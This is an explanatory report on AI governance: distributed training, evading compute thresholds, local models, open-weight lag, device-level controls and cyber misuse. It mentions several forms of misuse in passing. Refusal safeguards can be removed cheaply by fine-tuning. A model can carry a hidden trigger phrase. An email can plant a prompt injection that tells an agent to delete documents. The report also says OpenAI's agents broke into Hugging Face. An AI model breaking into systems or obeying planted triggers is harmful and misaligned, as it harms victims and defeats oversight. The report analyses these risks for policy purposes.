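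Reinforcement learning may suit volunteers better than pretraining, because most machines only have to generate attempts and send back text. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to Kryś and colleagues, later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, although the cause may have been the training recipe rather than the distance between machines. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

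### Detecting a run that a developer has split up

A developer could also divide a training run among small sites to avoid a law. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, which recalls the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each one below a reporting limit. Rahman (2026) simulated the strategy in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that a run could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds even if every site stayed below the strictest proposed registration limit.

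That result extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have tested. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain at the largest scales. The simulation also assumes that the developer has plenty of fresh text and can work for up to two years without being caught. The extra cost makes the strategy unattractive today, but stricter rules would give developers more reason to try it.

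Governments have few ways to notice such a run from official reports. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures and that none has set up an independent technical check. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, and capping everyone's connection speed would place an extreme burden on ordinary users. These are Rahman's ratings of four more promising measures, which are judgements and not test results:

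| Measure | Against companies and private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registration limits on memory as well as compute | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

Chip tracking works well against split training runs because they are inefficient. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a run split across 512 sites would need more than three times as many chips as one in a single data centre, so more chips would be missing from their registered locations. If chips also had to confirm their location, a large number stopping at the same time would itself be a warning. The main gap in tracking remains chips already in use, which newer training methods can combine with later chips.

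A registration limit based only on operations per second can also miss clusters of older chips, some of which have a lot of memory for their speed. Each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model, so its memory limits the model's size. Rahman therefore proposes that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Developers who stayed below both limits would have to train smaller models or divide each copy among several sites, and Rahman estimates that they would need about five times as many sites for the same quality.

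Rahman expects this change to spare ordinary research servers. It would spare a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory, but five of Nvidia's B300s already exceed the limit. Regulators would have to raise the limit as memory grew, or accept that it covered more and more university laboratories.

Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, because someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, according to Rahman, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. A similar programme could reward reports of unauthorised training without requiring new hardware, though it would be much less effective against a foreign government.

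Evidence found at one site may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman cites the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities, up to 18 a year. Because newer training methods can let a run continue after losing a site, Rahman recommends a coordinated inspection of all suspected sites. Investigators can use purchase records to find places to inspect, much as they trace money laundering. A private company in a market economy would struggle to buy enough chips for a frontier run without leaving such records.

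### Who is responsible for a jointly trained model

To stop a training run, a regulator needs someone to give the order to. For Covenant-72B, there were several candidates. The company Covenant AI ran the project and released the weights, a validator decided which contributions counted, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, but that full decentralisation was a stated goal.

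In a fully decentralised network, participants would coordinate directly, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs and replace any machine that dropped out. A court order against one participant wouldn't end the training run. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem, and it would also arise if such a network ran a finished model for users.

Legal responsibility is just as difficult to assign. Covenant-72B took nearly five times the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission treats a text-generating model as general-purpose, so its provider, most obviously Covenant AI, would have duties if the model entered the European market. Without an organiser, regulators could look only to the participants. If 70 of them shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold.

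Lawmakers could instead hold responsible whoever wrote the training software, paid for the contributions or published the weights. The publisher seems the best choice, because publishing is a deliberate decision, made when the finished model can be tested. A participant who lends eight chips may know little about what the model can do, and a programmer can't control every use of public code. But if every participant has a full copy, any of them could publish it anonymously. Some projects, such as those of the start-up Pluralis Research, divide the model's layers among participants, so no one needs to hold all of it.

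There are also good reasons not to ban community training. It could give people an alternative to the few companies that own most AI chips, and organisations could help train a model on private data, such as records from cars, without handing the data over. Kryś and colleagues suggest asking how much community-trained models add to existing risks. If the models remain far behind the frontier and society has time to prepare defences, governments may not need to intervene.

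### Does governing compute mean governing all computing?

*Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) rejects the whole approach. Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that "AI" is a loose label for many uses of one worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. Mueller's later paper, *It's just distributed computing*, compares five proposals for governing AI with these four parts and concludes that the proposals would require control of all four. In this view, governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller would prefer rules for particular applications.

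The history of compute policy gives this argument some support. The United States first restricted chip sales to China and later restricted rented chips, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues also covers small clusters and research. If training can spread over ordinary connections, a government that wants to stop every run above some size has a reason to monitor those connections too.

The political version of the objection is harder to answer. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In reply, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argued that governments wouldn't trust one another enough to pause, and that those that complied couldn't force a large power to do the same even if they caught it cheating. It added that a working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control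 of [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". Better verification would increase trust, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to enforce the agreement.

Defenders of compute governance reply that very few chips matter. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, repeats the earlier estimate of about one in 400,000. That figure makes the task look easier than it is, because it predates the AI boom and most of the other chips are far too weak to be a useful comparison. A better reply is that advanced training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, as GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* notes. Low-communication methods allow slower links between those chips, but they don't reduce the number a developer needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that volunteers discover, and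 they have far more hardware to use it on.

Mueller's standard of total control is also too demanding for many purposes. Tax authorities collect most of what people owe without watching every cash payment, and a law that makes the largest developers test their models is useful even if a small group escapes it. Rules for applications can't replace such a law, because some harms, such as theft of a model's weights, can happen before the model is put to any use. Mueller's argument is much stronger against a worldwide ban, which fails if even one capable group evades it.

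Better algorithms will make that distinction more important. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, matching a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in five years. That is less than INTELLECT-1 used with at most 112 H100s at different sites. A government that wanted to keep controlling models this capable would have to register smaller and smaller clusters, gradually moving towards the kind of control Mueller describes. It could avoid this by regulating only the largest developers at any given time, but others would eventually train models as capable as today's without its knowledge.

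## AI that runs on phones, personal computers and local servers

Anyone with a good gaming PC can download a language model about as capable as the best ones of a year ago and run it without an internet connection. No cloud company can see the user's questions or refuse service. Most of the policies described so far apply to large data centres and the companies that own or rent them, so they have little effect on a model once people have their own copies. What people can do with those copies depends mostly on their hardware, especially its memory.

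### Memory, speed and heat

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bits per weight. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB at 16 bits per weight and 15 GB at 4 bits. The device also needs memory for the intermediate results of the conversation and for the software that runs the model. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. That leaves room for a model of about 40 billion parameters on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer, which would increase the intermediate results to about 16 GB and reduce the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters.

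Speed depends on how fast the device can read its memory, because it has to read the weights again for every token:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The table applies this to typical hardware, with round figures for memory and bandwidth. Real speeds are lower.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Model at 4 bits | Top speed | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
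| High-end phone | 12 GB | 80 GB/s | 8 billion parameters, 4 GB | 20 tokens/s | 17 minutes |
| Laptop | 32 GB | 150 GB/s | 30 billion parameters, 15 GB | 10 tokens/s | 33 minutes |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 30 billion parameters, 15 GB | 120 tokens/s | 3 minutes |

People read about five tokens a second, so even the laptop is fast enough for ordinary chat, but it is very slow for a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mixture-of-experts models run much faster because the device reads only the parameters it uses for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. It takes up 17.5 GB of memory, but the laptop reads only 1.5 GB per token, so it could in theory produce 100 tokens a second.

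A phone can't use all 12 GB of its memory for a model, since the operating system and other apps need several gigabytes, and the memory shortage makes it expensive for manufacturers to add more. A phone battery also stores only about 19 watt-hours. If the phone draws 6 watts while it generates text, the 17-minute answer uses about 9% of the charge, and continuous use would drain the battery in about three hours. Phones also have no fan, so the processor slows down after a few minutes to avoid overheating. The graphics card can run all day, but it draws up to 575 watts and heats the room.

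A company or university can run much larger models on its own server. The 900-billion-parameter model from earlier sections needed about two dozen H100s at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, it takes 450 GB of memory and fits in a single server with eight H100s.

### Quantisation and distillation

Quantisation makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. If the weights in a block of 64 range from −0.7 to 0.7, the program can store one step size for the whole block, 0.1, and record each weight as a whole number of steps, which takes 4 bits. A weight of 0.34 becomes three steps, or 0.30. The shared step sizes take a little extra space, which helps explain why Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of half a byte. Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces quality only slightly. At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, and the model gets noticeably worse.

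Distillation improves a small model without making it bigger. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on answers written by its own much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later R1, which would fit on the phone in the table at 4 bits, scored 61%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%, and guessing would score about 25%. Small models do less well on questions about obscure facts because they have fewer weights to store them in.

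### How far local models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The single-card models trailed by six to seven months on GPQA Diamond and two other measures of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the gap in everyday use may be longer.

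More recent scores suggest a lag near the top of that range. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's data, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model of March 2025, scores 144.6, which makes the lag about 11 months. The estimate is rough because the uncertainty range for the Qwen model covers 10 points, and the frontier gains only 14 points a year. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy would probably score slightly lower. If the lag has stayed the same, the best single-card models of December 2026 are about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a year earlier.

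| Models | Measure | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, any size | Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight, one gaming card | Four measures, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open-weight, one gaming card | Epoch Capabilities Index, February 2026 | About 11 months |
| Open-weight, phone | One programming test, April 2026 | 23 months |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better, meaning that the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated rescorings. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Open-weight models also lag further behind on private tests, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,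 put the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

The phone figure has the weakest support. It comes from Tunguz, an investor, who found that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o on a test of short programming problems. A model can do well on such a test and still fail at long tasks.

The largest open-weight models are far too big for a laptop. The original GLM-5 has about 750 billion parameters, so even at 4 bits it needs a server like the one described above. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two such models from Chinese developers, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products popular.

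### Which controls reach a device

Compute thresholds apply to developers, and most leading open-weight models are below them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little over half the European threshold for systemic risk. It scores within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which took about 11 times as much compute, according to a speculative estimate. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are lower, between 4 and 5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year as training methods improve, which will let more models stay below the thresholds. After releasing a model's weights, even a developer above the threshold will learn of an incident only if someone reports it to them.

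Export controls cover some of the hardware. The RTX 5090 has a total processing performance of about 6,700, above the limit of 4,800, so an exporter needs a licence to sell it in China. Phones and ordinary laptops are far below the limit. The controls do not stop people elsewhere from downloading Chinese models. They could still affect local AI indirectly, because a Chinese developer with fewer chips has less compute for training its next model.

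The proposals for location checks and expiring licences leave out phones and ordinary laptops. Phones have some of the necessary parts, including secure hardware and firmware that blocks unsigned software. But companies sell roughly a billion phones a year, and a licensing authority that could switch them off would have enormous power over people's daily lives. The owner of a gaming PC controls nearly all its software and could easily remove such a check.

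Cloud monitoring can't cover AI models that run on a user's own device, but it does cover people who rent chips to run open-weight models. Many users of the largest open-weight models probably rent chips, because an eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### What providers can do that local software can't

When a model runs in a data centre, the provider can keep records of what people ask it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. A provider can also quickly correct a flaw for all users or withdraw a dangerous model. When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, outsiders have no logs to examine or accounts to close. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and the developer cannot recall the old copies.

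Ansari's September 2026 paper classifies 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and finds that commercial providers already sell the underlying technology for 15. Ansari rated the mechanisms for large cloud services. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The table uses Ansari's definitions to sort all 20 by whether they could still work on a device.

| Where the mechanism works | Mechanisms | Value on a device |
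|---|---|---|
| Only with a provider between user and model | Identity checks, access licences, rate limits, regional limits, records of where requests run, signed tool calls, suspension | None |
| On the device itself | Token counts, counts of reasoning tokens, logs of which experts ran, attestation, source citations, readable reasoning, output filters, agent permissions, sandboxes | Depends on the owner leaving them on |
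| Before release | Reports of capability tests | Useful, but only for the original weights |
| Not ready anywhere | Mathematical proofs of each answer, hardware certificates for each answer, energy records for each request | None yet |

The mechanisms that work on the device mainly protect an owner who wants protection. A sandbox, for instance, limits which files and programs an agent can use. If an email contains hidden instructions to delete the owner's documents, the agent can't carry them out. But an owner who wants to misuse the agent can turn the sandbox off.

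Attestation could be more useful because another computer can require it. A bank could refuse to deal with an agent unless the customer's phone proved that it was running an approved model. This would protect only the bank's own service, and it would shut out customers with unusual devices or software.

Ansari rates 13 of the mechanisms adequate against a poorly resourced user of a commercial service, but none against a state that runs the model on its own computers. Someone running a model on a laptop is unlike a state in most ways, but also controls the computer the model runs on. Ansari concludes that a local open-weight model has "no shared monitoring substrate", and suggests governing the hardware instead. That could work for a server full of H100s, but it is hard to see how it would work for laptops.

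### Privacy, access and resilience

The strongest argument for local AI is privacy. A doctor can summarise patient notes, or a lawyer can search a client's files, without sending them to another company. The text can still leak if someone steals or hacks the device, but there is no central store of millions of people's conversations for a thief to steal or a government to seize.

Local models also work where internet connections are poor, and their only cost per question is electricity. The cost advantage is shrinking for people who are online. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, so many users will find it cheaper to pay for a hosted model than to buy a $2,500 graphics card.

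Users of local models also don't depend on a provider that might raise its prices, suffer an outage or leave their country. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences like this can stop millions of other attacks. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can.

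In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to the news site The Record, the chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

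Some of the concern about Chinese models is justified. A developer can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and a customer may not discover this by testing. But a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China and can block the model's internet access. A ban in sensitive infrastructure seems reasonable, but the case for avoiding these models in a restaurant delivery app, for example, is much weaker. A ban would also bring American developers more customers, whether or not it improved security.

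### What attackers do with open-weight models

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September 2026. Attackers take software made for authorised security tests and connect it to cheap, capable open models or to illegally resold access to models. The resulting agents can search a network continuously and cost little to run. The NCSC found that they exploit only familiar weaknesses, and that basic security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents are also fairly easy to detect for now.

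This is good evidence that open-weight models help attackers, but it doesn't show how much they help. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together, without separate figures for each. It also doesn't distinguish models run on attackers' own machines from models run on rented chips. If criminals couldn't get open-weight models, some would presumably buy more stolen access to hosted models, though providers could then at least close the accounts they found.

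Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix, work out what was wrong, and attack people who still have the old version.

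Open-weight models also seem to be catching up in this field. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best one was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November. This timing fits the rise the NCSC has seen since September, although better attack software could also explain the rise.

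### What could work instead

*Testing before release.* Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so a developer needs to find out beforehand whether they are dangerous. Testers should also try fine-tuning the model to misbehave, because someone else will do so after release. AISI and CAISI have both evaluated GLM-5.2, but a test after release can only warn people. According to The Next Web, the White House's new voluntary reviews don't cover open-weight models, and an American rule would in any case have little power over a Chinese developer. China's own government could require tests, which makes this a natural subject for the dialogue between the two countries. Such a rule would also need to cover what happens when a model fails. If the only consequence is a published report, a developer under commercial pressure may release the model anyway.

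Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, often for a few hundred dollars or less. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that users can easily bypass the safeguards of open-weight models. Developers could instead leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training text. Anyone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would then have to find the material and train the model on it. Leaving material out wouldn't work for cyberattacks, because a model that can find and fix a bug can usually exploit it too.

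*Duties on device makers and app stores.* Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can easily install. A law could require them to reject AI apps that lack output filters, or companion chatbots that lack age checks. These rules would protect children and careless users but do little to stop criminals, who can use a PC and install software from anywhere. A law could also cover model-sharing sites, but users could still send banned weights to one another directly. Stricter enforcement would require device makers to scan people's private files for banned models, which would remove much of the privacy that makes local AI attractive.

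Defending likely targets helps whether the attacker's model runs in a data centre or on a home computer. A hospital, for example, is safer if it installs updates quickly. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to prepare for a surge in security fixes. The surge has started. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Software makers could also publish each fix and ship the update at the same time, which would shorten the gap that Epoch AI exploited. Outside computing, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

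Defence seems the most dependable of the four because it needs no cooperation from the person misusing the model. It is also expensive, and the organisations that most need it often have old equipment and few security staff. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by paying for upgrades at hospitals and water companies before open-weight models match the latest closed ones.

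### Why large teams of agents still need data centres

A single agent can run on a PC, but a thousand need far more memory. With a 30-billion-parameter model loaded, an RTX 5090 has about 14 GB left. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that is enough for one agent with an 8,000-token working memory, and almost enough for two. Even with two agents per card, a team of 1,000 would need 500 cards, which could draw about 290 kilowatts. Newer methods make each agent's working memory take up less space. If they cut that space tenfold, the team would still need about 50 cards.

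Long tasks are also slow on local hardware. At 120 tokens a second, the card needs about 23 hours to write 10 million tokens. A thousand such tasks, one after another, would take more than two and a half years. A data centre can finish them in days because it has thousands of chips and generates tokens for many agents each time it reads the model's weights. Even data centres are struggling to keep up with demand for tokens, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports is growing much faster than supply.

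Agents could also work from many separate computers, because they can cooperate by exchanging text, which doesn't need the fast connections that training requires. A criminal with 10,000 infected gaming PCs could run an agent on each, but the model would have to fit on one graphics card, which would put it about a year behind the frontier. The PCs' owners might also notice the noise and the electricity bill. Anyone who wants a large team of the most capable agents still has to rent or own data-centre chips, and a cloud provider that checks its customers might notice those who rent.
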